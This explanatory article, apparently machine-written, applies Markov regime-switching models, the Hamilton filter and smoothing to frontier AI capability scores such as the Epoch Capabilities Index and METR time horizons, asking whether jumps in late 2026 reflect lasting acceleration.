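# Regime-switching models for detecting persistent shifts in AI capability progress

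## What it means for a jump in AI capability to last

A regime-switching model is a statistical model for a series that follows different rules at different times. Economists use such models for output and employment, which behave differently in expansions and recessions. The model estimates the dates of the changes from the data. It starts with a probability for each rule and revises those probabilities as data arrive. In the study of artificial intelligence (AI), the series is the score of the best AI model available, and the rules are different speeds of progress.

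The method is most useful just after a surprise. Suppose the best AI models have been gaining 12 points a year on a common scale, and a company then releases a model 6 points above the trend line through earlier records. A forecaster must now predict the scores of the next four releases. Adding 12 points a year to the new score gives higher predictions than returning to the old line. Both sets of predictions will be too low if the company has found something that will keep speeding up its work. The forecaster cannot tell from the new score alone which of the three forecasts is right, because it is consistent with all of them.

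### Putting models on one scale

Researchers measure AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. A benchmark is informative only while models get some of it right and some of it wrong. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, estimates that this period lasts one to three years. For example, neither of two maths benchmarks could track progress all the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, solved 92% of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but 1% of OTIS Mock AIME, a set of mock competition problems. By August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about 90% of the competition problems.

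The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each AI model has a capability, *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, α, which reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*)),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The paper estimates all these numbers together, by least squares, from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Overlap makes this possible. Models that took both an easy and a hard benchmark reveal how far apart the two are, and that distance then connects a model that took only the easy one with a model that took only the hard one.

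The formula's predicted scores stay the same if the same number is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and the slopes are halved. The scale therefore has to be fixed at two points, and Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those 20 points correspond to a rise from 7% to 87% on the competition problems, and from 1% to 25% on the easier tiers of FrontierMath, a much harder set. A single number is a reasonable summary because benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

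In principle, a ten-point difference means the same anywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability* objects that this equal spacing comes from modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ.

The frontier is the best score reached by any model released up to a given date. Ho and colleagues found that it had risen in roughly a straight line, even though their method doesn't use release dates. A jump can therefore be defined as a departure from that line.

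A second scale, the time horizon, has more concrete units. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, says that picking out the file most likely to hold a password takes a person a few seconds. Writing a short script to process a table of data takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes, and repairing a neural network with scrambled internal word representations takes an engineer about eight hours. METR times people with relevant expertise and averages the times of their successful attempts.

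Rein described a doubling about every seven months, which had brought the horizon to about two hours by September 2025. At that rate, the horizon would have been one hour in early 2025, 30 minutes in spring 2024 and 15 minutes in 2023. On an ordinary axis, each step is twice as tall as the one before, so the newest model always seems far ahead of the rest. On a logarithmic axis, every doubling has the same height, so steady doubling forms a straight line and a real change of speed appears as a bend.

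The logarithm also links the two scales. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and when Epoch launched the ECI, about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. Epoch AI estimates that record-setting models since September 2024 have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for an older type of model. At 5 points per doubling, 14 points a year means the time horizon doubles roughly every 130 days. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, gives 129 days for METR's own measurements, though its trend begins in 2023. The two scales therefore show similar rates of progress, at least over this period.

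### One release, one noisy reading

Each data point is a single release, and companies choose the dates. Epoch's list of record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, has 13 entries between September 2024 and June 2026. The gaps between them range from 16 to 104 days, and the gains range from 0.3 to 6 points.

Every score is also uncertain. The last model on that list, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The previous record, 161.7, falls inside that interval, so Claude Fable 5 may not have been better than the model it displaced. Old scores change too, because Epoch refits the whole index whenever it adds models or benchmarks. Kimi K2, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2025, scored 135 in an early version of the index and 141 in September 2026.

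It is important to separate the level of capability, which is the score at a given date, from its pace, which is how fast the score rises in points per year. A forecaster can estimate the level from one release, give or take a few points, but estimating the pace takes at least two releases, and errors in both scores affect the result. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro beat the previous record by 2.3 points after 28 days, equivalent to 30 points a year. A year earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro had added 2 points in 104 days, or 7 points a year. Epoch's fitted line rises by 14 points a year over the period that includes both releases.

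### Three futures after the same jump

After a jump, progress can stay faster, return to its old pace but keep the gain (a one-time step), or fall back to the old trend line. The invented scores below assume a release every three months and an old pace of 12 points a year, which rises to 24 in the case where progress stays faster.

| Release | Old trend line | Pace stays faster | One-time step | Back to the old line |
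|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 153 | 153 | 153 | 153 |
| 3 | 156 | 156 | 156 | 156 |
| 4 (the jump) | 159 | 165 | 165 | 165 |
| 5 | 162 | 171 | 168 | 162 |
| 6 | 165 | 177 | 171 | 165 |
| 7 | 168 | 183 | 174 | 168 |
| 8 | 171 | 189 | 177 | 171 |

The three futures have identical scores up to the day of release 4, so no analysis of those scores can distinguish them. A year later, the highest and lowest scores differ by 18 points. At 5 points per doubling of the length of task a model can complete, that is a twelvefold difference in length.

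Each future would have a different cause. A lasting change in how companies develop models, such as using AI systems to speed up research, would keep the pace high. One unusually large training run could produce a step, after which new models would improve at the usual rate from the higher level. A return to the old trend line would suggest that the score overstated the model's capability, perhaps because its developer had tuned it to the benchmarks. Epoch acknowledges this weakness in its index.

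The frontier cannot fall, because it is the best score so far. In the last column it stays at 165 until release 7, so a chart of records would show nine months without a new one. The chart would omit releases 5 and 6, whose scores show the fallback. Epoch fits its trend only to models that set a record on release, and anyone working from such a list has to treat a long gap between records as evidence of a fallback.

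The phrase "progress will revert to trend" can therefore mean that the pace reverts, which leaves the following year's models 6 points above the old line, or that the level reverts, which removes those 6 points. "One-off" is also ambiguous. Globaia asks whether the latest jump on the public index is "a one-off or the start of a steeper climb", where a one-off is a single rise in the level. Further down the same page, Globaia considers whether a speedup at Anthropic was a "one-time jump", meaning a rise in the pace that then holds, so that 2027 would bring two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. A forecaster who confused these two meanings could use the third column of the table when the fourth applies, or the reverse.

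### Regimes, hidden states and noise

A regime is a period in which progress follows one stable rule, such as one average pace. The regime in force at a given time is a hidden state: nobody observes it, and forecasters infer it from the scores. Noise is whatever moves a score away from the rule, and it comes in two kinds. Measurement noise affects a single reading and is gone at the next release. There is also real luck in how much developers gain between one release and the next, and that luck stays in the level. In symbols:

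- measured score = true level + measurement noise
- true level = previous true level + (pace of the regime × time since then) + luck

Release 4 in the table was 9 points above release 3, when a gain of 3 points would have been normal. If later models return to the old trend line, the most likely explanation is that release 4's true level was 159, the other 6 points were measurement noise, and the regime never changed. If the pace stays faster, a fast regime began around release 4 and is still in force, and the gain in its first quarter was large even for that regime.

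The one-time step is harder to classify because either a fast regime that lasted a single quarter or a slow regime with one very lucky quarter would produce it. Both explanations imply the same scores for releases 5 to 8, but they lead to different forecasts because a fast regime that has appeared once may appear again.

A large jump does not necessarily mean that a new regime has begun. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, it beat the previous record by 6 points, the largest gain on Epoch's list. But o1 was only 1.6 points above the trend line that Epoch later fitted, and the next record-holder was 0.4 points below it. Much of o1's gain was ordinary progress over the three months since the previous record.

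### The jump of November 2026

A current example comes from the autumn of 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra led the index with a score of 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), almost exactly on Epoch's trend line. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and Globaia, which redraws Epoch's data, puts its score at 174. By then Epoch's line, extended from data of 1 September, had reached about 168, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174 for the next record-setting model.

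Claude Fable 5.2 was therefore about 6 points above the line, at the top of the range expected from the old trend. The comparison is rough because Epoch has refitted the index since drawing the line, which may explain part of the gap.

The next release already provides a little evidence. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that those two models top the ECI, and GPT-6.2 Astra comes from a different company, OpenAI. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on a separate index, with GPT-6.2 Astra 5 points above GPT-6 Astra. Strong results from two companies make it less likely that the jump was a lucky reading of one model. But a second-place model does not set a new record, so it cannot show that the frontier is still rising faster than before.

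The three futures now lead to different predictions. Epoch's line reaches 170 at the start of January 2027 and, if extended further, 174 around mid-April. If later models fall back to the line, Claude Fable 5.2's record should stand until about mid-April. If the jump was a one-time step, a record set at the start of January would be near 176. If the pace has risen for good, each new record will be further above the line than the last.

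## How a hidden-state model updates its belief with each release

The standard regime-switching model is the Markov-switching model. *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (Hamilton, 1989) used it to separate recessions from expansions in the United States, and most later versions keep the same structure. One part of the model describes how scores grow within each regime, and another describes how often the regime changes. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, then combines the two.

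### Two regimes and the chance of moving between them

The simplest version has two regimes, normal and fast. Time runs in equal periods, such as quarters, and the data are the frontier's gains from one quarter to the next:

gain in a quarter = μ + noise,

where μ is the average gain in the regime now in force. The noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. This one term covers both measurement noise and real luck, a simplification that matters when releases come close together.

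Suppose the mean quarterly gain μ is 3.5 points in the normal regime and 7 points in the fast one, and the standard deviation σ is 2.5 points in both. The 3.5-point figure matches Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, and the others are invented for illustration. The regimes overlap with this much noise, so about one normal quarter in twelve brings a gain of 7 points or more.

The regime itself follows a Markov chain, which means that the chances for the next quarter depend only on the regime in this one. *Markov Switching* (2020), a review of these models, describes this as limited memory. A transition matrix lists the chances:

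| Regime this quarter | Normal next quarter | Fast next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Fast | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Each row of the matrix adds up to 1, so the chances of staying in the normal regime (0.95) and the fast regime (0.80) determine the other entries. *Markov-switching autoregressive model* (Hamaker and Berkhout, 2026) calls these staying probabilities. A regime with staying probability *p* lasts 1 / (1 − *p*) quarters on average, which is 20 quarters for the normal regime and 5 for the fast one.

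Over a long period, the share of quarters in the fast regime is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.20.

This 20% is a natural starting probability when nothing is known about the current regime. *Regime-Switching Models* (Hamilton, 2005) lists two alternatives, starting at one half or estimating the probability from the data.

The states in this example are persistent, because the chance of a fast quarter is 80% after another fast quarter but only 5% after a normal one. If the two rows of the transition matrix were identical, each quarter's state would be independent of the previous one. If the chance of staying fast were 100%, the model would become a change-point model, in which the fast regime never ends.

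### From one score to the next

Before the first score arrives, the chance of the fast regime is 20%. The quarter then brings a gain of 8 points. The forecaster needs to know how well each regime explains that gain, and the height of its bell curve at 8 gives the answer. For a gain *y*, the height is

f(*y*) = exp(−(*y* − μ)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π)).

The height at 8 points is 0.147 for the fast regime and 0.032 for the normal one, so the gain is 4.7 times as likely in a fast quarter. That alone doesn't make the fast regime 4.7 times as probable, because fast quarters are rarer to begin with. Bayes' rule accounts for this by multiplying each height by the probability that its regime had before the score arrived:

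- fast: 0.20 × 0.147 = 0.029
- normal: 0.80 × 0.032 = 0.025

These products don't add up to 1, so the forecaster divides each by their total. The fast regime's share is about 54%. This is the filtered probability, which is the chance that the fast regime is in force now, given the data so far.

The next quarter may have a different regime, and the transition matrix allows for that. A fast quarter could come about because the fast regime continued or because a normal one ended:

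0.80 × 0.538 + 0.05 × 0.462 = 0.45.

So the predicted probability for the coming quarter, before its data arrive, is about 45%. This is lower than 54% because a fast regime is more likely to end than a normal one is to turn fast. If several quarters passed without data, repeating this step would lower the probability to 39%, then 34%, and eventually back to 20%.

The 45% now replaces the original 20%, and the calculation repeats. Suppose the second quarter brings a gain of 7 points, the fast regime's average. That gain is 2.7 times as likely in a fast quarter as in a normal one, so the filtered probability rises to 69%. If the gain is 3.5 points instead, it is 2.7 times as likely in a normal quarter as in a fast one, and the probability falls to 24%.

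In general form, the loop has two lines:

- predicted(fast) = *p*(fast → fast) × filtered(fast) + *p*(normal → fast) × filtered(normal)
- filtered(fast) = predicted(fast) × f(*y*, fast) / [predicted(fast) × f(*y*, fast) + predicted(normal) × f(*y*, normal)]

The filtered probabilities on the first line are from the previous quarter, and those on the second line are from the current one. Economists call this loop the Hamilton filter. Kole's *Markov Switching Models* (2010) derives it in the same way for weekly returns on US shares. Old scores don't need to be stored, because the latest filtered probabilities already reflect everything those scores imply about the current regime under the model.

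A gain of 5.25 points, halfway between the two averages, is equally likely in both regimes, so it leaves the odds of the fast regime unchanged. Each point above that multiplies the odds by 1.75, and each point below divides them by 1.75. This factor depends heavily on the noise, σ. If σ were 5 points instead of 2.5, the gain of 8 points would raise the probability of the fast regime from 20% to only 27%.

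Persistence also makes two moderate surprises in a row as informative as one large one. If the filtered probability starts at 20%, a single quarter of about 7.7 points raises it to one half, as do two consecutive quarters of 6.6 points each. Chauvet and Hamilton (2005), in *Dating Business Cycle Turning Points*, found a similar pattern in US output. The chance of a recession reaches one half after a single quarter in which output shrinks at an annual rate of 3.4%, or after two in a row at 1.8%.

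### Judging a past quarter with later data

The second quarter's data also changes the estimate for the first. If the fast regime tends to last, another large gain makes it more likely that the first quarter was already fast. This revised estimate is called the smoothed probability, which is the chance that a regime was in place at a past date, given all the data, including what came later.

With two quarters there are only four possible histories. The probability of each is its starting probability, multiplied by the transition probability and the two bell-curve heights, then divided by the total for all four:

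| Regimes in quarters 1 and 2 | Gains of 8, then 7 | Gains of 8, then 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, fast | 65.4% | 22.6% |
| Fast, normal | 6.1% | 15.0% |
| Normal, fast | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Normal, normal | 25.0% | 61.2% |

Adding the first two rows gives the smoothed probability that the pace was already fast in the first quarter. That probability rises from the filtered estimate of 54% to about 72% if the second quarter brings 7 points, and falls to about 38% if it brings 3.5.

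The right-hand column also shows the probability of each of the two explanations for a one-time step. After gains of 8 and 3.5 points, there is a 15% chance that a fast regime came and went, and a 61% chance that the regime stayed normal and the first quarter was lucky. There is also a 23% chance that the fast regime is still in force and the second quarter was a poor one.

Listing every history soon becomes impractical, because each new quarter doubles their number. Thirteen quarters have 8,192. The economist Chang-Jin Kim published an efficient alternative in 1994. It runs the filter forward to the last quarter and then works backwards, one quarter at a time:

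smoothed(fast) = filtered(fast) × [*p*(fast → fast) × *R*(fast) + *p*(fast → normal) × *R*(normal)],

where *R* is the next quarter's smoothed probability of a regime divided by its predicted probability. In the last quarter the smoothed and filtered probabilities are the same, so the backward pass can start there. For gains of 8 and 7 points, the formula gives

0.538 × (0.80 × 0.689/0.454 + 0.20 × 0.311/0.546) = 0.715,

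the same answer as the table. *R* is above 1 when later data made a regime look more likely than the forecaster had expected, and below 1 when they made it look less likely.

Smoothed probabilities are more reliable than filtered ones, but they require later data. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private organisation that dates US recessions, similarly took until July 2003 to announce that a recession had ended in November 2001. For output data, Chauvet and Hamilton propose a compromise of waiting one extra quarter before naming a turning point, which they found reduces the risk of a wrong call. The equivalent for AI would be to withhold judgement on a jump until the next quarter's models are out. Forecasters who need an answer on the day of a release can use only the filtered probability.

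### Where the numbers come from

The example takes the averages, the noise and the staying probabilities as known. In practice a researcher has to estimate them, and the filter makes this possible. The total used for normalising, 0.055 in the first quarter, measures how likely the observed gain was under the chosen numbers. Multiplying these totals over all quarters gives the likelihood, which measures how well one set of numbers explains the whole series:

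*L* = f(*y*₁) × f(*y*₂ | *y*₁) × f(*y*₃ | *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

For gains of 8 and 7 points, the likelihood is 0.055 × 0.105 = 0.0058. If the fast regime's average were 10 points instead of 7, the likelihood would be 0.0033, so an average of 7 fits those two quarters better. Maximum likelihood estimation searches for the set of numbers that gives the highest *L*. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of *L*, which turns the product into a sum.

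The search can be difficult. Kole warns that the likelihood has many local peaks, where no small change in the numbers improves the fit although a quite different set would fit better. A common approach is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps:

1. Take the current guesses for the averages, the noise and the staying probabilities, and calculate smoothed probabilities for every quarter.
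2. Treat those probabilities as weights and calculate new guesses. A quarter with a 72% chance of being fast counts as 0.72 of an observation for the fast regime and 0.28 for the normal one.

The new average for the fast regime is then a weighted average of all the gains. The regime's new staying probability is the expected number of moves from fast to fast, divided by the expected number of fast quarters before the last quarter in the data. The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but the algorithm can stop at a local maximum, so researchers run it from several starting points. Kole suggests starting with staying probabilities of about 0.9, because regimes tend to persist.

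Bayesian researchers often use Gibbs sampling instead. It starts with a guess at the regime of every quarter. The computer draws random values for the averages, noise and staying probabilities that are plausible given those regimes, then draws new regimes that are plausible given those values, and repeats the cycle many thousands of times. The share of draws in which a quarter was fast is its smoothed probability of being fast. Unlike the figures in the example, this share allows for uncertainty about the averages and staying probabilities. The researcher must also state prior beliefs about these values, and with a short series those beliefs can largely determine the answer.

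Estimating a two-regime model doesn't show that there are two regimes. Hamilton explains that the usual test, which compares the likelihoods of a one-regime and a two-regime model, can't use its standard reference values because a one-regime model has no transition probabilities to estimate. Researchers can instead use tests designed for this purpose or compare how well the models forecast.

### Hamilton's recessions

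Hamilton fitted the model to quarterly growth in US gross national product (GNP), a measure of total output, from 1952 to 1984. His version also allowed each quarter's departure from the regime's average to depend on the departures in the previous four quarters. He did not label which quarters were recessions, but the fitted model had one regime in which output shrank by about 0.4% a quarter and another in which it grew by about 1.2%.

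Hamilton estimated staying probabilities of 0.755 for the shrinking regime and 0.905 for the growing one. The duration formula then gives average lengths of 4.1 quarters for recessions and 10.5 for expansions. He also estimated that a typical recession permanently lowers the level of output by 3%. This is a downward version of the one-time step, since growth returns to its old pace but output stays below its old path.

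Later work raised doubts about how stable these estimates are. Boldin (1996), in *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton’s Markov Switching Model Approach*, fitted the same model to revised figures for the same years and found three peaks in the likelihood. One was close to Hamilton's estimates, but the other two fitted slightly better. At one of these, output fell by 1.6% in a bad quarter, and the chance of staying in the bad regime was 0.21. At the other, that chance was zero, so the bad regime never lasted longer than a quarter. When Boldin extended the data by two years, to 1986, the peak near Hamilton's estimates disappeared.

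The same model, fitted to about 130 quarters of the same series, could imply that bad spells lasted a year or only a quarter, depending on which peak of the likelihood the computer found. A forecaster in a recession would therefore have reached very different conclusions about the following quarter. Boldin obtained more stable results with three regimes (recession, normal expansion and rapid growth), especially when each had to last more than one quarter.

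Chauvet and Hamilton, however, provide evidence that a simple model can recover real regimes, at least from a long series with many recessions. They used gross domestic product, a closely related measure, from 1947 to 2004, left out the dependence on earlier quarters, and took the NBER's dates as a benchmark. Of the 45 quarters that the NBER classified as recession, 35 (78%) were followed by another recession quarter. For expansions the figure was 95%, and recessions made up 20% of all quarters. Estimates from the growth figures alone, without the NBER's dates, were very close to these three percentages, which are also almost the same as those in the illustrative example.

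A Markov chain also assumes that a regime's age has no effect on its chance of ending. Lam (1997), in *A Markov Switching Model of GNP Growth With Duration Dependence*, dropped that assumption and found that US expansions become less likely to end as they age, while recessions become more likely to end. If fast periods of AI progress resembled expansions, a speedup that had lasted a year would have a higher staying probability than a new one, but there are too few such periods to check this.

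Relying on one summary number can also hide a shift. Qin and Qu (2026), in *Regime-Switching Models for Disaggregated Data*, fitted a two-regime model to US output from 1972 to 2019, and the model essentially missed the recession of the early 2000s. When they applied the same kind of model to 30 components of output together, it identified every recession. Some components carry a clearer signal than others, and adding them up mixes the clear signals with the noisy ones.

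The Epoch Capabilities Index is also a summary, so a model fitted to the index alone could miss a change that is clear in some benchmarks. But fitting the benchmarks separately would be harder than it was for output, because each benchmark is informative for only a short time.

Qin and Qu also let the amount of noise differ between regimes, so that one extreme quarter has less influence on the estimated averages. AI scores may need similar treatment, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are becoming harder to measure. If that makes recent scores noisier, a model with constant noise would give recent jumps too much weight.

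### When releases come at uneven intervals

Output figures arrive every quarter, but the gaps between record-setting AI models have ranged from 16 to 104 days. A one-quarter transition matrix is wrong for both extremes, since a regime has much less time to change in 16 days than in a quarter.

A continuous-time Markov chain solves this problem by replacing the quarterly probabilities with rates. At any moment the normal regime has a rate of turning fast, *a*, and the fast regime has a rate of turning normal, *b*. The chance of being in the fast regime after a gap of *t* quarters is

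- π + (1 − π)e^(−(*a* + *b*)*t*), if the regime is fast now;
- π − πe^(−(*a* + *b*)*t*), if the regime is normal now,

where π = *a* / (*a* + *b*) is the long-run share of time in the fast regime. Rates of 0.058 and 0.230 per quarter reproduce the transition matrix in the example when *t* is 1. The last column of the table starts from the filtered probability of 54% that followed the gain of 8 points.

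| Gap until the next release | Fast now, fast then | Normal now, fast then | Predicted probability of fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 days | 96% | 1% | 52% |
| One quarter | 80% | 5% | 45% |
| 104 days | 78% | 6% | 44% |

The expected gain must also shrink with the gap between releases. Over 16 days, it is 0.6 points in the normal regime and 1.2 in the fast one. Whether the noise shrinks too depends on its source. Luck in development builds up over time, so its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is proportional to the gap. Measurement noise has the same variance at each reading, however short the gap.

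A real release shows how much this matters. OpenAI's o3 took the record from Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025, 16 days after the latter's release. Epoch AI puts the two scores at 147.1 and 144.6, a gain of 2.4 points. Suppose the chance of the fast regime just before o3 was 20%, and the other numbers are those of the example:

- Converting the gain into a quarterly rate gives 13.9 points. Entering that figure as if it were a full quarter's gain raises the chance of the fast regime to 97%.
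- Scaling the gap correctly and treating all the noise as luck raises the chance to 37%.
- Scaling the gap correctly and treating all the noise as measurement error, still with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, raises the chance to 22%.

The first calculation is a mistake, though an easy one to make with annualised growth rates. Choosing between the other two depends on the evidence. Epoch's 90% intervals for the two scores overlap (142.6 to 147.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 145.3 to 148.5 for o3). Measurement error could account for much of the gain, so the release was weak evidence of a change in pace.

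A fuller model separates the two kinds of noise by tracking the true level as a second hidden quantity. This also corrects a flaw in the basic filter, which treats the errors in consecutive gains as independent. If one score is 2 points too high by chance, the gain up to it is 2 points too large and the next gain is 2 points too small.

The improvement makes the calculation harder because the estimate of the true level now depends on the entire sequence of past regimes. Hamilton describes two solutions. One is Kim's 1994 approximation, which averages over older sequences so that their number stops growing. The other is Bayesian simulation, such as Gibbs sampling.

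Even then, the formulas treat release dates as unrelated to the regime, but a company may hold a model back until it has a large improvement to announce. The bell curve also gives an 8% chance of a negative gain in a normal quarter, whereas a frontier made up of records can never fall. Using the best new model of each quarter, whether or not it set a record, would avoid this mismatch.

### What analysts of AI progress use instead

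No one appears to have published a Markov-switching model fitted to AI capability scores. The closest in name is *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), which assigns each AI model a "regime state" based on its scores on a programming benchmark and a science-question benchmark. It does not estimate a hidden chain over time.

Analysts who look for speedups generally use breakpoint regressions, which fit one straight line before a certain date and another after it. Either the analyst or the computer chooses the date. Ho and colleagues searched their capability scores this way and found a break in April 2024, after which the frontier rose 1.95 times as fast, just short of the doubling they had set as the threshold for an acceleration.

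*TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, uses a Chow scan. The scan tries a break at every release date that leaves at least three models on each side. It compares the fit of two separate lines with the fit of a single line, and keeps the date with the largest improvement. The study's main measure, the compute multiplier, doubled every 14 months before the break and every 3 months afterwards, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. That interval allows for uncertainty about the break date, because the researchers chose the break again in each resampled dataset.

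Other analyses choose the split in advance. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several kinds of curve on four measures of progress. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models performed best across three of the measures, and the fourth showed no acceleration. Anthropic places breaks at specific Claude models. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, moving the break from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 more than doubled the estimated speedup.

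Breakpoint regressions suit short series because they have few parameters to estimate. However, they don't allow for another change, so anyone who extends the second line is assuming that the new pace will last. Hamilton objects to treating a shift as if it had been certain to happen. He thinks a full model should include the process that caused the shift and usually allow for a change back.

AI data provide little help with that last step. Epoch's trend lines for the frontier show one change of pace and no return to the earlier one. If a researcher fitted a two-regime model to such a series and it classified every later quarter as fast, the maximum likelihood estimate of the chance of staying fast would be exactly 1, only because no fast period had ended. A lower figure, such as the 0.80 in the example, has to come from the forecaster's judgement or from experience in other fields.

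## The view that jumps are one-off and the old pace returns

The simplest reading of a jump is that big gains happen occasionally and one is a poor guide to when the next will come. A training run may go unusually well, or a new method may work better than its inventors expected. The next model then has to beat a higher score, and its developer can't count on the same luck. Forecasters who take this view start from the new level but expect progress to return to its pace before the jump.

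Past results give this view some support. OpenAI's o1 made the largest gain on Epoch AI's list of records, but the next model to set a record was slightly below the trend line.

### Each quarter as a separate draw

The economist Richard Quandt proposed a model of this kind in 1972. Goldfeld and Quandt (1973), in *The Estimation of Structural Shifts by Switching Regressions*, describe it as a choice by nature between two regimes, with probabilities λ and 1 − λ. The regime in one period has no effect on the choice in the next. If λ is the chance of a fast quarter, the height of the probability curve at a gain of *y* is

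h(*y*) = λ × f(*y*, fast) + (1 − λ) × f(*y*, normal),

where the two f terms are the bell-curve heights that the Hamilton filter also uses. The likelihood of a whole series is the product of these heights, one per quarter. A product is the same in any order, so a series with all its large gains in a row has exactly the same likelihood as one with those gains scattered.

EViews' *User’s Guide*, the manual for a statistics program, treats independent switching as a Markov model in which every row of the transition matrix is the same. Suppose λ is 0.20, the long-run share of fast quarters in the earlier example. Both rows then give a 0.80 chance of a normal quarter next and a 0.20 chance of a fast one, and the prediction step becomes

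predicted(fast) = 0.20 × filtered(fast) + 0.20 × filtered(normal) = 0.20.

The two filtered probabilities always add up to 1, so the answer is 20% no matter how sure the forecaster is about the current regime. The table compares this with the persistent model, which again starts from a 20% chance of the fast regime.

| Gain this quarter | Chance this quarter was fast | Next quarter fast, independent states | Next quarter fast, persistent states |
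|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 points | 9% | 20% | 11% |
| 8 points | 54% | 20% | 45% |
| 12 points | 92% | 20% | 74% |

A forecasting formula in Engel and Hamilton (1989), in *Long Swings in the Exchange Rate*, covers both models. Applied to this example, the chance of a fast regime *j* quarters ahead is

π + *k*^*j* × (filtered(fast) − π), where *k* = *p*(fast → fast) + *p*(normal → normal) − 1,

and π is the long-run share of fast quarters. In the persistent example *k* is 0.80 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.75, so the probability moves a quarter of the way back to 20% each quarter. With independent states *k* is 0.20 + 0.80 − 1 = 0, and it returns at once. Both models expect the old pace to return eventually, but they disagree about how long that takes.

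The "old pace" is the long-run average, which includes the occasional fast quarter. In the example it is 0.20 × 7 + 0.80 × 3.5 = 4.2 points a quarter, compared with 3.5 in a normal quarter. A trend line fitted through past jumps already includes them, so a forecaster who extends it shouldn't add an allowance for future ones.

Independence also means that, if the averages and the noise are known, later data can't help determine whether an earlier quarter was fast. After a gain of 8 points, the chance that the quarter was fast stays at 54% whatever happens next, whereas in the persistent model the next quarter's gain could raise or lower it.

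### A higher level, or a score that falls back

If one quarter adds 7 points instead of the usual 3.5 and the old pace then returns, the frontier stays 3.5 points higher than it would otherwise have been. Because 3.5 points is a normal quarter's progress, the frontier also reaches every later level three months early. At the normal pace of 14 points a year, the 6 points by which Claude Fable 5.2 exceeded Epoch's line equal about five months of progress.

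An outlier is different, because only the reading moves and the true level does not. Suppose a score is 6 points higher than expected in the second of three quarters:

| | Gain in quarter 1 | Gain in quarter 2 | Gain in quarter 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No surprise | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| Level step | 3.5 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 16.5 |
| Outlier | 3.5 | 9.5 | −2.5 | 10.5 |

A step produces one unusual change in the series, whereas an outlier produces two in opposite directions if the series includes models that don't set a record.

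On the day of the release, a forecaster can only guess how much of the surprise will last. *Stochastic Permanent Breaks* (Engle and Smith, 1998) presents a model for series with many temporary shocks and a few permanent ones, in which a large shock is more likely to be permanent than a small one. One rule with this property counts a share *e*² / (γ + *e*²) of a surprise of *e* points as permanent, where γ sets how large a surprise has to be before most of it counts. If γ is 9, the forecaster counts 4.8 points of a 6-point surprise as permanent, but only 0.6 points of a 2-point one.

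Engle and Smith applied their model to the relative prices of pairs of stocks, but the premise is less secure for AI records. When several models are about equally capable, the one with the luckiest score sets the record, so record scores are more likely than others to be too high.

### Causes that would run out

A jump is more likely to be a one-off if its cause can't repeat. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in the spring of 2026, appeared to represent six months of progress in about two on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index. AECI scores are not directly comparable with those of the public index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several possible causes of this jump.

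Todd first suggests that the result was a fluke, since one uncertain data point should barely move the estimated trend. Time-horizon measurements from the same period show how uncertain a single reading can be. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The previous leader, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The estimate more than doubled in two and a half months, but the bottom of the interval allows for almost no progress. Cotra explains that the test had few very long tasks and that many of their human completion times were guesses.

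The index's uncertainty is less extreme, but its scores also change. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put GPT-6 Astra at 169, up from the 166 Lee reported in September. This reduces Claude Fable 5.2's lead over the previous record from 8 points to 5. They describe Fable 5.2's score as notable but "just one data point".

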